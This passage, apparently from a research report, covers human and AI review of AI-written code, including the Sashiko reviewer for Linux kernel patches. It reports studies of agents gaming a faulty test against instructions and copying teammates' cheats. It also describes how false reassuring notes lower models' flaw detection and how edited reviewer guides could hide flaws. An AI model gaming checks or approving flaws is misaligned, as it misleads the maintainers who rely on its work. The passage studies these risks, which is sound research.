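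Projects that stop accepting pull requests drop out of new samples. Suppose ten projects each get 100 agent requests. Eight of them merge 70 each, and the other two, which get mostly low-quality requests, merge 20 each. The overall acceptance rate is 60 per cent. If those two projects then stop accepting pull requests, the rate among the rest is 70 per cent, even though the agents' code and the reviewers' judgements haven't changed. GitHub's public interface shows whether a project accepts pull requests now but not when it stopped, so researchers have to work out the date from announcements and old policy files.

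## Experiments on whether reviewers catch flaws

A repository's records show whether a maintainer merged a change, but not whether that was the right decision. Researchers can test reviewers' judgment by giving them code with known flaws and counting the flaws they miss and the good changes they reject. Both counts matter because a reviewer who rejected everything would never miss a flaw.

### Human reviewers and the AI label

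Many reviewers believe they are more careful with AI-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman et al., October 2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Each person answered matching questions about human-written and AI-written requests. About 53 per cent said they started with high or very high trust in human code, compared with about 16 per cent for AI code. If they ran out of time with part of a change still unclear, 19 per cent said they would block a human-written request and 44 per cent an AI-written one.

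Respondents also wanted different evidence for AI-written and human-written code. Fifty-five per cent said that reasoning through the critical cases themselves most often persuaded them to approve AI-written code, compared with 29 per cent for human code. They relied less on test coverage for AI-written code, which is sensible when the same agent may have written the tests. But people don't always review code the way they say they do. Respondents also knew that the survey was comparing the two kinds of code, which may have encouraged them to report a difference.

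The experimental evidence is less clear. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), 385 participants reviewed a set of changes and accepted or rejected a suggested revision labeled as written by either a person or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, but participants accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complicated.

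Rahman and colleagues describe an older experiment by Huang and colleagues, in which 37 students reviewed changes that supposedly came from a man, a woman or a machine. The students accepted the machine's changes slightly less often. The machine was an automatic repair tool from before LLMs, so the result may be weak evidence of how people treat a modern coding agent.

Labelling code as machine-written may lead people to check it more. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) discusses a laboratory study by Tang and colleagues, in which 28 participants could not reliably recognise machine-written code without help. Those who knew that an LLM had written the code checked more and did better on some measures, but their workload also rose. The participants were repairing short pieces of code, though, not deciding whether to accept a stranger's patch.

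The maintainer who accepted Sasha Levin's LLM-written kernel patch said they would have reviewed it more carefully if they had known its origin. The study by Tang and colleagues makes that believable, but the experiment with 385 participants gives less reason to think a label alone would have changed the decision.

None of these three experiments tested whether a fluent AI-written explanation makes a human reviewer less careful. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) summarises research on other decisions that people make with AI help. Explanations can make people rely on the AI too much, but they reduce this overreliance when checking the AI's answer is much easier than working it out alone. A reviewer can easily check a three-line fix against its explanation, but not a new scheme for reusing the kernel's memory.

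### Maintainers and patches that passed the tests

The closest experiment to a maintainer's normal work is METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, each with automated tests that check whether a patch solves it. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 AI-written patches for 95 of these problems. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged. METR did not tell them which patches came from people.

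The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the 47 human patches, so they rejected about 15 changes that their own projects had once merged. Many of the rejected patches were probably close to acceptable, since the maintainers rated about 85 per cent of all the human patches as at least four-fifths of the way there. METR used the 68 per cent as a baseline, so a model would score 50 per cent if the maintainers accepted 34 per cent of its patches.

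On that scale, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their patches than when automatic tests did. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. They rejected some for poor style, but others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the original problem.

The comparison puts the AI models at a disadvantage because each had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after comments. But METR also made it easier for them by asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks. The problems were mostly small, and the original human fixes changed about 17 lines on average.

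The study came out in March 2026, but its newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Current models may do much better. METR found weak evidence that maintainers' acceptance rate was rising more slowly than the test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when it counted only models that were the best available at their release.

These results show that maintainers notice problems that tests miss, but not how many problems the maintainers missed, because METR had no independent list of flaws to compare with their verdicts. When a maintainer rejected a patch that the project had once merged, either the rejection or the original merge could have been the mistake.

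### AI reviewers and patches that only look right

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 90 agent-written patches for which it had something close to an answer key. The patches were for Django, a Python framework for building websites, and all had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. Using stricter tests and their own later check of every patch, the researchers classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. Three Claude models reviewed each patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before answering. The models could read the project's code and run their own tests, but could not look up the official fix online.

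| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 37 | 2 | 4.4 cents |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 26 | 2 | 9.5 cents |
| Opus 5.5, high | 25 | 2 | 12.0 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5, low | 36 | 2 | 2.3 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 27 | 3 | 4.7 cents |
| Haiku 5.5, low | 43 | 2 | 0.2 cents |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 28 | 4 | 0.8 cents |

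More effort helped, but even the best setting let through 25 of the 55 wrong patches. At low effort, Opus accepted 18 patches without reasoning first, and six of those were wrong.

About one in six Django patches that pass the ordinary tests are wrong by the stricter tests, or 167 in every 1,000. At the rates in the table, Opus at medium effort would accept 79 of those 167 and reject 48 of the 833 correct patches. This would raise the share of correct patches among those accepted from 83 to 91 per cent. Each review costs under ten cents, which is good value, but the project would still need somebody to find the 79 wrong patches that Opus accepted.

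The answer key may be wrong about 32 of the 55 patches it marks as wrong, because the original bug reports may not have asked for the behaviour that the stricter tests check. Tests from pull requests are sometimes too strict because developers wrote them to check one particular change, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*. Some of the AI reviewers' apparent mistakes may therefore have been correct decisions. When Shen and colleagues left out the 32 disputed patches, too few remained to show that high effort was better than low. A Claude model decided which patches were disputed, and no person has repeated that work yet.

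Opus also seemed to have memorised many of the official fixes during training. Given only the bug reports, it reproduced 67 per cent of the changed lines that the reports did not contain. It accepted 71 per cent of wrong patches when its reviews drew on memorised fixes, compared with 46 per cent otherwise, though the gap could be partly because the patches in the first group were harder. A model reviewing a new kernel patch would have no memorised official fix to draw on.

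Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose software has an AI reviewer check every change before it is merged. They have a commercial interest in AI review, but they concluded that no setting was a strong barrier to wrong patches.

AI reviewers can catch far more than half of planted flaws, but they may also reject sound changes. For *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026), researchers planted defects in scientific code and had eight models review the changes. The models caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects that reached them, and wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of 69 sound changes. The model that caught the most defects, gpt-5.6-sol, also rejected the most sound changes. The researchers still chose it for their project, where AI agents do the extra work caused by false rejections. A volunteer maintainer who wrongly rejected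 40 of 69 good patches would soon lose contributors.

Catch rates also depend on whether the reviewer can tell what the code should do. *The Specification as Quality Gate* describes small tests with five Python functions, each containing one planted bug. AI reviewers caught anywhere from none to all of the bugs, depending on the model and on how much specialist knowledge the function required. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between known values. In all five reviews of that function, the AI criticized the code for assuming the data was sorted, missed the real bug and declared the function correct. A reviewer who has never seen a device's manual faces the same difficulty with a driver that misuses the device.

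### How much reassurance sways a model

Liu and Gao tested models on security flaws in C and C++, which much critical software is written in. Their main set had 187 pairs of functions from 60 projects, including 26 pairs from the Linux kernel. Each pair was a function with a known vulnerability and the same function after developers fixed it.

Without notes to guide it, the model deepseek-chat found 45 per cent of the vulnerable functions. A second DeepSeek model, which reasoned before answering, found 78 per cent but cleared only 36 per cent of the fixed ones. It flagged more functions than the first model but was not much better at telling a vulnerable function from a fixed one. The models were given one function at a time and none of the code that called it, so a reviewer with access to the whole project might do better.

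The researchers then added true and false notes about the code. Deepseek-chat detected 75 per cent of vulnerable functions when the notes were true, but 64 per cent when notes on the same code falsely said that a missing safety check was present. Detection fell by 13 to 19 percentage points in four of seven other models. False alarms did not have this effect. When a note wrongly said that a fixed function lacked a check, deepseek-chat's accuracy rose from 67 to 79 per cent, apparently because the warning led the model to look for the check and find it.

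A reassuring patch description could have a similar effect on an AI reviewer, but the experiment doesn't show that, because its notes were formatted as output from an analysis tool. Most of the models also ran without step-by-step reasoning, and none came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

Asking the models to treat assurances as unproven claims seemed to help at first but failed on new examples. Liu and Gao had more success when the model first checked each note against the code in a separate step. This check raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points on functions it had not seen. The gain for a second model was half as large and not statistically significant.

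Information about a patch's author can also affect a model's review. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) tested how such information, and the verdicts of earlier checks, affected eight models, all of which changed some of their answers. According to Liu and Gao, the information mainly changed how readily the models reported a flaw, and had less effect on their ability to tell good code from bad. They also cite a smaller test by Thornton in which misleading comments had no significant effect on leading models, so the weakness may vary a good deal.

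A project can reduce this risk by withholding the author's name and track record from its AI reviewer. Human maintainers have good reasons to consider the track record, but they can do so after reading the AI's comments.

### Agents that see another agent cheat

In the experiments above, the reviewer worked alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied what AI agents do when they can see each other's work. It covered 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past the test. An agent could obey by submitting a correct solution anyway, or by stopping and reporting the fault.

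Seven per cent of the agents working alone broke the rule. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions. When the record contained a cheat that the automatic check had accepted, 94 per cent of the agents who saw the cheat also cheated. When the record contained only honest work, 4 per cent did.

Some agents cheated without seeing a bad example. Of 68 agents that worked alone with an empty record and read that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 cheated. In teams that also had an empty record but did not read that sentence, 4 of 68 did. A project that promises to merge anything that passes its tests might encourage cheating in the same way.

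Catching cheats only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated. Warnings worked best when they came early. After one honest agent had pointed out the faulty test, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the record contained no verdict on the cheat, and 82 per cent did if it showed that the cheat had been accepted.

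The results varied between models and between problems. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But about four-fifths of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. In networks of 256 agents, cheating on one problem rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds when nobody posted a warning, but on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

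These experiments differ from a real open-source project. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and in most an automatic check decided what to accept. No agent could pass every test honestly, whereas a contributor to a real project can tell the maintainer that a test is wrong, and the maintainer can fix it.

Public projects do have a close equivalent to the shared record, though, because they keep accepted changes, and usually rejected ones, where any later agent can read them. If a hurried maintainer merges a shortcut, the next agent may copy it even though the project's rules forbid it. Maintainers therefore have a reason to remove a bad shortcut even if it does no harm where it is.

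### From the experiments to kernel review

Kernel maintainers usually know their part of the code far better than laboratory participants know the code they are shown. METR's maintainers are the nearest match, but they reviewed short fixes in Python. Expertise ought to help with the complicated code that misled participants in the 385-person experiment, but the kernel has much more of that sort of code, including code prone to race conditions.

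Most of the experiments gave each reviewer one look at a finished change. On a kernel mailing list, several people may discuss a patch through several versions. One of them may know something the others don't, so a project could catch a flaw that every reviewer in an experiment would miss. Later reviewers also see earlier opinions because the discussion is public. A Reviewed-by line is a form of reassurance, and Liu and Gao's results suggest that an AI reviewer should check the code before reading that line.

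In the Django experiment, 61 per cent of the patches were wrong, a very different share from what maintainers see in ordinary work. People who know they are in an experiment probably also expect flaws and look harder than a maintainer who has already reviewed dozens of patches that day. Laboratory results may therefore overstate how many flaws reviewers catch in practice.

When fewer patches are wrong, false alarms also make up a larger share of the rejections by any reviewer, human or AI. If one patch in six is wrong, about two-thirds of the rejections by Opus at medium effort would be justified. If only one in 50 is wrong, Opus would correctly reject about 11 out of 1,000 patches and wrongly reject about 56, so roughly five out of six rejections would be mistakes. The estimate of false rejections comes from only two patches, so the true figure could be quite different.

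Nobody knows what share of flaws Linux kernel reviewers catch. They rejected all three of the Minnesota experiment's buggy patches, but nobody has a complete list of the flaws in ordinary patches. Maintainers who catch 40 flaws in a month can't tell whether they missed two or 200.

Two reviewers who read the same patches independently could provide a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed. Suppose the first finds 30 flaws and the second finds 20, with 12 in common. The second reviewer found 12 of the first one's 30, or 40 per cent. If the second reviewer also found 40 per cent of all the flaws, there are 50 in total. The two found 38 between them, so both missed 12. The estimate is too low when both reviewers tend to find the same easy flaws. With 16 in common, the estimated total would be about 38, only four more than the 34 they had found between them. Two copies of the same AI model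 would be a poor choice of reviewers because they would probably find many of the same flaws.

Researchers can also test reviewers on old patches whose bugs developers have since found, as in the test of the AI reviewer Sashiko on past kernel bugs. This gives them a known set of bugs to check the reviewer's findings against, but the set can't include bugs that nobody has found yet.

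## AI review of Linux kernel patches

On 17 March 2026, Roman Gushchin, a kernel developer at Google, announced an AI reviewer called Sashiko. It reviews every patch sent to the main Linux kernel mailing list, and patches on several other kernel lists. BPF developers already received AI reviews by email, and networking developers had their own AI reviewer, but Sashiko covers far more of the kernel.

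Google pays for Sashiko's computing. Gushchin's colleagues there helped build the program, and the Linux Foundation now owns it, according to the announcement quoted in *Re: Introduce Sashiko* (Stoakes, 2026). Anyone may copy and change Sashiko's code, but at launch it relied on Google's proprietary Gemini 3.1 Pro to review patches. LWN therefore called it an open-source system on a proprietary foundation.

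### How Sashiko reviews a patch

Sashiko begins by applying the patch to a copy of the kernel's source code. This can fail because developers often write patches for a subsystem's tree rather than the mainline. If a memory-management patch has no stated starting point, Sashiko tries that subsystem's trees, then linux-next, then the mainline. If the patch applies to none of them, the website shows that it "failed to apply".

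Sashiko then sends the model the patch along with related commits, whole files and other background. This can be a lot of text. A review shown in Conffab's *Google Engineers Launch “Sashiko” For Agentic AI Code Review* (2026) used about 1.8 million tokens of input (a token is a chunk of text, often shorter than a word) and produced about 2,500 tokens of output and one serious finding. Much of the input was probably the same code sent several times, because the model goes through the patch in stages. The Linux Foundation's *Sashiko* page lists eleven:

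| Stage | What the model does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Considers whether the change is a sound idea and whether it would break existing programs |
| 2 | Compares the code with what the commit message claims |
| 3 | Follows the code step by step, looking for logic errors and failures it doesn't handle |
| 4 | Looks for memory that the code never releases, or uses after releasing it |
| 5 | Looks for threads that could block or interfere with each other |
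| 6 | Looks for security holes |
| 7 | Checks how drivers handle their hardware |
| 8 | Merges duplicate findings |
| 9 | Weighs each concern against any reasons the earlier stages gave for dismissing it |
| 10 | Checks what remains, drops false positives and estimates severity |
| 11 | Writes the report as a polite email with comments between the lines of code |

Gushchin first tried a set of prompts (written instructions for a model) by the kernel developer Chris Mason, with few changes. Gushchin (2026) reported in *Re: Introduce Sashiko* that splitting the review into stages raised the share of bugs found by almost 10 per cent. Sashiko still uses Mason's guides to individual subsystems, which explain assumptions in the code that a reviewer might not guess. Kernel developers maintain these guides, but Mason (2026), also in *Re: Introduce Sashiko*, wrote that they were "mostly AI generated".

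If Sashiko reviews the same patch twice, it may find a bug the first time and miss it the second, or find a different one.

At first, Sashiko's reports appeared only on a website. Gushchin promised not to send them to a subsystem's public list until its maintainers agreed, and considered copying maintainers only on serious findings. For BPF, Alexei Starovoitov suggested sending every report to the author and the BPF list but not to individual maintainers. Sashiko now sends reviews by email, and developers can run it on their own computers before posting a patch.

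### What its figures measure

Gushchin tested Sashiko on 1,000 recent bugs that later fixes had traced to particular commits. It found 53.6 per cent of them, up from the low thirties a couple of months earlier. He credited the improvement to better models, the stages and the guides.

The 1,000-bug sample can't show whether Sashiko reviews better than people, because it contains only bugs that human reviewers missed. The Linux Foundation nevertheless cites those misses on its page in describing Sashiko as in some sense "already above the human level". If 100 faulty patches arrived and reviewers stopped 80, Sashiko would find about 11 of the other 20. That would be a great help, but nobody has measured how many of the first 80 it would find. If it found 50, it would catch 61 of the 100 on its own, fewer than the reviewers, but it would still be well worth using alongside them.

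Some of the bugs were build failures or performance problems that are very hard to see by reading code, so even an excellent reviewer would not score 100 per cent. But Gemini's training data may have included some of the fixes, as Claude Opus's apparently did in the Django experiment. The test also does not count anything else Sashiko reported about those 1,000 patches, right or wrong.

False positives are harder to count because somebody who knows the code has to judge each one. The Linux Foundation puts the rate "well within 20% range", based on limited manual checks, and considers most of those cases debatable. In a larger count from 1,500 email threads, about 85 per cent of findings were true and 10 per cent were false positives. For findings rated high or critical, accuracy was almost 97 per cent.

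These are good figures, but emails record only what people bothered to write. If a patch author ignores a wrong finding without replying, it isn't counted as a false positive. An author may also make a pointless change because it is quicker than arguing, which makes a wrong finding look correct.

Commit messages also mentioned Sashiko 140 times in seven weeks, which shows that developers act on at least some of its reports. That is a small number compared with the 14,251 commits in Linux 7.0, but developers don't have to credit Sashiko, and they may fix a bug it found before the final version of a patch without mentioning it in the commit message.

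### Morton's rule

The memory-management developers were the first to argue seriously over how much authority Sashiko should have. Andrew Morton, the subsystem's longtime head, took in a set of patches from Lorenzo Stoakes, who maintained parts of it. Half a day later, Sashiko listed possible problems with the patches. The emails that followed are in Stoakes (2026), *mm/huge_memory*.

Morton first suggested waiting a day for the author to read the AI review and perhaps send a new version, then waiting another day. On 21 March he said he would not take patches that Sashiko had failed to apply, or any others until "all Sashiko questions are resolved or convincingly refuted".

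Stoakes had just worked a 13-hour day revising three sets of patches. Two of them applied to the memory-management tree but not in Sashiko, a problem that a patch author can't fix. Stoakes had thanked Gushchin for the tool more than once and had used it to fix several bugs, but objected to a rule that Morton had announced without consulting the reviewers. In Stoakes's experience, about half of Sashiko's comments had some merit, and the rest could be wildly wrong or irrelevant. Sashiko could also keep producing comments as long as someone paid for the tokens, while the people checking them had limited time.

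Pedro Falcato, another kernel developer, pointed out that the subsystem had no rule requiring a human maintainer to review a patch before it was merged. He called it "almost insulting" to require the AI's approval but not an expert's.

Morton replied that very little unreviewed code got through in practice. Mike Rapoport, another of the subsystem's maintainers, found that 40 per cent of memory-management patches in Linux 6.15 had neither a Reviewed-by nor an Acked-by line. By 6.19 the share had fallen to 13 per cent, after the subsystem gained more maintainers and reviewers for its individual parts. Stoakes applied a stricter test and found that 229 of 1,358 patches since 6.15, or 17 per cent, had reached Torvalds without one of those maintainers writing or approving them. Both counts left out DAMON, a part of the subsystem that Morton considered a special case.

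If about one patch in six is merged without approval from a maintainer who knows that area, the case against Morton's rule is stronger. But this also supports one of his arguments for Sashiko, because an AI reviewer that finds half of the bugs people miss could find many in those patches. Morton's "Rule #1" was not to add bugs, and he was willing to merge less code if it was less buggy. Rapoport answered that the same reasoning would justify waiting for human reviewers, who can also judge whether code will be hard to maintain.

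Gushchin did not support Morton's rule as stated. He thought it reasonable to demand an answer to critical and high-severity findings, but not to everything an LLM raised, particularly as the next run might raise something else. Stoakes preferred to let the maintainers of each part of the kernel decide which findings mattered, and wanted a simple tick or cross on the website to mark findings as good or bad. The two positions are close, but the 97 per cent figure for serious findings, if right, supports Gushchin's.

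A month later, on 21 April, Morton announced that he would begin to step away from running the subsystem (LWN, *A new era for memory-management maintainership*, 2026). He was still handling patches in November.

### Counting by review or by comment

Morton and Stoakes disagreed about how often Sashiko was right partly because they counted different things. Morton searched for his own emails that mentioned Sashiko and looked at the replies. In 22 cases the patch's author agreed that it needed changes, and in 2 the author said it didn't. Morton called this "a really high hit rate". Excluding the unclear cases, authors agreed 92 per cent of the time.

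Another 10 to 15 emails had no reply yet. Stoakes counted 10 of them as failures, along with the two refusals and one unclear reply, and got 22 out of 35, or 63 per cent. Each of those 22 reviews had at least one correct comment, but the patch's author still had to read all the other comments.

The share of reviews with at least one correct comment can be high even when half of all comments are wrong. If each comment independently has a 50 per cent chance of being correct, a review with two comments has at least one correct comment 75 per cent of the time. That rises to 87.5 per cent with three comments and about 94 per cent with four. Morton's 92 per cent and Stoakes's 50 per cent could therefore both be accurate for the same reviews.

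The 85 per cent figure from the email threads is harder to reconcile with Stoakes's estimate. Sashiko may have improved after March, or it may do worse on memory management than elsewhere. "Noise" is also broader than "false", so a correct remark about a bug unrelated to the patch would count as a true finding in one tally and as noise in the other.

### Reports about older code

Sashiko reads the code around a patch, so it also finds bugs that were there before. In *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (bexelbie, 2026), Brian Exelbierd, who works on Linux at Microsoft, measured how much of Sashiko's output consists of these older bugs. He sorted the 466 findings in 204 reviews of memory-management patches, using a script that searched for phrases such as "not introduced by this patch".

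About 72 per cent of the findings concerned the patch itself, 12 per cent concerned how the new code would interact with existing code, and only 9 per cent concerned older bugs. The script couldn't classify the rest. But the older bugs were concentrated in 19 per cent of the reviews, where discussion of them took up 28 per cent of the text on average and added about 19 lines. In a few reviews, it took up more than three-quarters of the text.

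Four in five patch authors receive no reports of old bugs, but the rest may get a substantial report on somebody else's mistake. Exelbierd observed that such an author is now the person who has been told about it. Sashiko hardly ever repeated a finding across different patches, so repetition does not explain maintainers' irritation. The script did not check whether the findings were correct.

Gushchin worried that many old bugs would stay in the kernel forever if Sashiko stopped mentioning them alongside new patches. Yadav (2026), in *Networking deletions for 7.1*, suggested showing the old bugs separately so that people could quickly see the problems with the patch itself. That would take very little work. It would also make the old bugs easier to ignore, but an author who came to fix something else may not be the right person to deal with them.

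### Invented hardware and changing answers

Some false findings take much longer to dismiss than others. Stoakes found one based on a misreading of how a common kernel warning was defined, which someone who knew the definition could reject quickly. Marc Zyngier, who maintains the code for running virtual machines on Arm processors, complained about a worse kind, in which an AI agent gets "creative about specifications" and reports a bug based on a processor detail that doesn't exist. The report sounds plausible enough that a maintainer has to go through the specification to disprove it.

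*Citation Needed* (Tabba, 2026) quotes this complaint and argues that such a finding does more harm than a missed bug. That depends on the bug, since a missed security hole can do far more harm than an afternoon spent checking a processor manual. But Tabba is right that with enough of these findings, maintainers will stop reading the reports and miss the good findings too.

Tabba, who works at Google, wrote the guides that Sashiko uses for Arm processors and for KVM, the kernel's virtual-machine code. He says thin guides leave the model to guess. His own guides have helped catch real bugs, but one claim in them was wrong from the start and another became wrong when the code changed. He proposes treating the guides like code, with a named owner for each guide, a reference for every claim, and every rule tested on a past patch whose verdict is known. Even with a correct guide, the model could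 reach the wrong conclusion.

An attacker who could edit the AI reviewer's guides could add a plausible sentence that led it to ignore a particular kind of flaw, and people reviewing later patches would see nothing wrong in the patches' history. Moving the guides into the kernel's own repository, which developers discussed at a meeting earlier in 2026, would at least put changes to them through kernel review. Kicinski (2026) described a simpler idea for networking in *docs*. He hoped to give the AI reviewers the kernel's ordinary documentation instead of keeping a separate set of guides. People read that documentation too, so they are more likely to notice mistakes in it.

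Authors also complain that the findings change from one review to the next. David Hildenbrand found it "particularly annoying" when Sashiko's review of a new version contained new bad findings. If each review had a 30 per cent chance of raising at least one false point, the chance of an author having to deal with at least one over four versions of a patch would be 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 per cent. Real bugs first reported in version four are welcome, but they also make it hard for an author to know when the work is finished. Stoakes feared that newcomers would keep rewriting sound code in response to false findings.

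Morton asked whether Sashiko could drop an objection if the next version's commit message justified the code. To make this possible, Gushchin planned to give it the earlier versions and the discussion. This should save authors from answering the same question twice, but it also gives more weight to what they write. Sashiko has sometimes accepted a commit message's claims at face value, even though its second stage is supposed to check them. Liu and Gao found that false assurances made several models miss more security flaws. Wu and Lu's patches also came with reasonable explanations.

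### Torvalds's answer and networking's several models

By July the argument had moved from false positives to whether the kernel should use AI reviewers at all. The dispute centered on Sashiko, Ferreira (2026) reported in *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process*. In a message quoted by Willison (2026), Torvalds told the kernel's media mailing list that Linux was "not one of those anti-AI projects" and that those who objected could make their own version or walk away. He wrote that people might have doubted AI's usefulness a year earlier, but not any more. He admitted that AI could be painful for maintainers and said the solution was to make the tools help them. Nobody would have to use AI, he wrote, but he would ignore anyone who tried to stop others from using it.

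DeVault (2026), in *AI in Linux*, replied that avoiding LLMs was getting harder. A developer who dislikes them can write patches without one, but now has to deal with AI-written comments on those patches. This seems correct, at least in subsystems whose maintainers expect developers to answer the comments. DeVault's main objections concern energy use, hardware prices and the influence of AI companies, subjects Torvalds had declined to discuss. These objections affect who is willing to keep contributing, though not whether Sashiko finds bugs.

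The networking developers wanted more AI review. In April Kicinski wrote that ideally they would run Sashiko on all three major models and combine the results, but they couldn't afford it. *Recommended local LLM-assisted review for netdev submissions?* (Kharat, Kicinski and Lunn, 2026) reports that Google's copy ran on Gemini, networking's ran on Claude, and the two found different things. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reports that by August Kicinski had secured a budget through Meta and the team was running several leading models on each patch to weed out invented findings.

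How much a second model helps depends on how maintainers treat findings that only one model reports. Suppose two models each find half of the bugs, independently. If maintainers see everything that either model reports, they see 75 per cent of the bugs and all of both models' mistakes. If they see only what both models report, they see 25 per cent of the bugs and very few mistakes, since two models are unlikely to produce the same false hardware detail. One model could also check the other's findings against the code, which could remove mistakes without losing as many bugs. Models tend to miss some of the same bugs, so a second model would help less than in this example.

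Two AI reviewers can also disagree, and someone then has to decide between them. In November Phillip Lougher, who created and maintains the SquashFS file system, said he was close to quitting as its kernel maintainer, according to OpenNET's *Мэйнтейнер SquashFS оказался на грани ухода из-за AI-рецензирования патчей* (2026). Lougher had prepared 23 patches after a run of AI-generated bug reports. Only four fixed problems that AI had found, and he had found the rest himself. Morton then sent him a further review by Claude Fable, which identified one real bug that could crash the kernel when debugging output was on. Morton supplied the fix and considered most of the review's other points optional.

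Lougher complained that AI reviewers could find fault with anything and that their advice could be circular. He had added a check on block sizes in response to a Sashiko review, and Claude's review then listed that check as a problem. Both reviews might have had valid points, but Lougher had to work that out himself. The bug Claude reported shows why Morton keeps sending such reviews, though Lougher's reply suggests they can burden a sole maintainer.

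### More capacity, or more to check

Gushchin and Brewer argued in *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system* (Google, November 2026) that reviewing code, rather than writing it, has always limited the speed of large open-source projects. An AI reviewer eases that limit only if people spend less time on its findings than they would spend finding the same bugs themselves.

If checking a finding takes 10 minutes and half of the findings are right, reviewers spend 20 minutes checking for each real bug. If 85 per cent are right, they spend about 12. Few people could find a subtle memory error in unfamiliar code in 20 minutes, so even on Stoakes's figures Sashiko seems to save time in finding bugs. Stoakes made a similar point in an exchange with irogers on the kernel developers' social network, writing as ljs that AI "can be 'superhuman'" at the tedious job of working out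 whether a series of events could cause a problem.

However, finding more bugs doesn't necessarily save reviewers time. Without Sashiko, they would have missed many of these bugs and spent no time on them, so the 20 minutes are extra work now in return for less trouble later, perhaps for somebody else. A maintainer who gets a clean report still has to review the patch, because Sashiko missed 46 per cent of the bugs in its own test and isn't a reliable guide to whether the kernel should have the feature.

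Who checks the AI's findings makes a great difference. In April, Kicinski thanked a developer for "reviewing the review" of a network driver patch, a task that otherwise took maintainers a lot of time. In the same thread, *net/mlx5e* (Kicinski, 2026) quotes Mark Bloch, whose company had begun running three AI tools on every commit internally. Bloch found the extra work manageable so far. If patch authors deal with the findings before posting, maintainers receive better code and spend less time on it. Authors also usually know their own patch best, so they should be quicker to spot a false finding.

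A proposed addition to the networking documentation asked patch authors to deal with valid AI findings before a maintainer had to repeat them. This works well for a company with paid staff but less well for a beginner. In the proposal's discussion thread, *docs: netdev: document AI-assisted review tooling*, a developer wondered what would happen when inexperienced authors tried it. They are the least able to tell which findings are valid. They also have to pay for the model if they run Sashiko themselves, while Google pays for the reviews that arrive after a patch is public.

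The networking subsystem's statistics fit this mixed picture. Its mailing list is much busier, but maintainers are merging hardly any more code. AI review seems to have helped them keep up with more patches without giving them spare time.

### Relying on a few companies' models

Google supplies both the model and the money for the main Sashiko service, and AI reviews of networking patches depend on a budget through Meta. If either company withdrew its support, maintainers would have to find other funds or go back to reviewing without AI. By then they would have far more patches to review, and perhaps fewer people in the habit of checking every error path. Sashiko also works with Claude and several other services, so it could change supplier. But in March Gushchin described the combination of models, prompts and tools as "very brittle", so a new model might not work as well with the existing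 guides.

A supplier can also change how Sashiko reviews patches by updating the underlying model. Updates have helped so far, and Gushchin's team saw a big improvement when it moved from Gemini 3.0 to 3.1. A human reviewer's judgement rarely changes overnight, but maintainers who have learned which of Sashiko's findings to trust may have to learn again after an update.

Most kernel patches are public before Sashiko reviews them, so privacy matters less than it would in a company. But developers keep some security fixes private at first, and running one through Sashiko would send it to the model's provider. The Linux Foundation leaves it to users to make sure they are allowed to share what they send.

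Flaws that the model itself consistently misses would be harder to deal with, especially if the same model helped write the patch. A corrupted model that deliberately approved flaws would also be harder to deal with, though there is no sign that any of these models does this. The best protection is that Sashiko can comment on a patch but can't merge it. Morton's rule would have let it hold patches back but not approve them, so the greater danger is that a tired maintainer treats a report with no findings as a review.

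Maintainers can test Gemini and Claude even though they can't inspect them. Sashiko includes a program that measures its reviews against known bugs, so developers could repeat Gushchin's test whenever a supplier changes the model, using bugs found after the model was trained. They would also need a set of patches known to be sound so that they could count false alarms. Gushchin asked for such a set when he announced Sashiko, but Stoakes replied that he wasn't sure the kernel had any perfect commits.

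## What maintainers and reviewers report

Repository records don't show why a maintainer gave up on a patch, or how well anyone understood the code they merged. To find out, researchers have to ask people or read what they have written, though maintainers are more likely to write a blog post when they are fed up.

### What reviewers want before they start

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners, who said they trusted AI-written code less than human code and described when they would be willing to review it. The researchers recruited them by emailing reviewers from projects that receive agents' pull requests and from other mature open-source projects, and by advertising on LinkedIn. About half the respondents had reviewed more than 40 AI-written pull requests.

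One set of questions described eight kinds of change, all of which had passed a project's automatic tests. Respondents said how likely they were to accept each one without asking for more explanation, first if a person had written it and then if an AI had. These are the shares who answered "likely" or "very likely":

| Change | Written by a person | Written by an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
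| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
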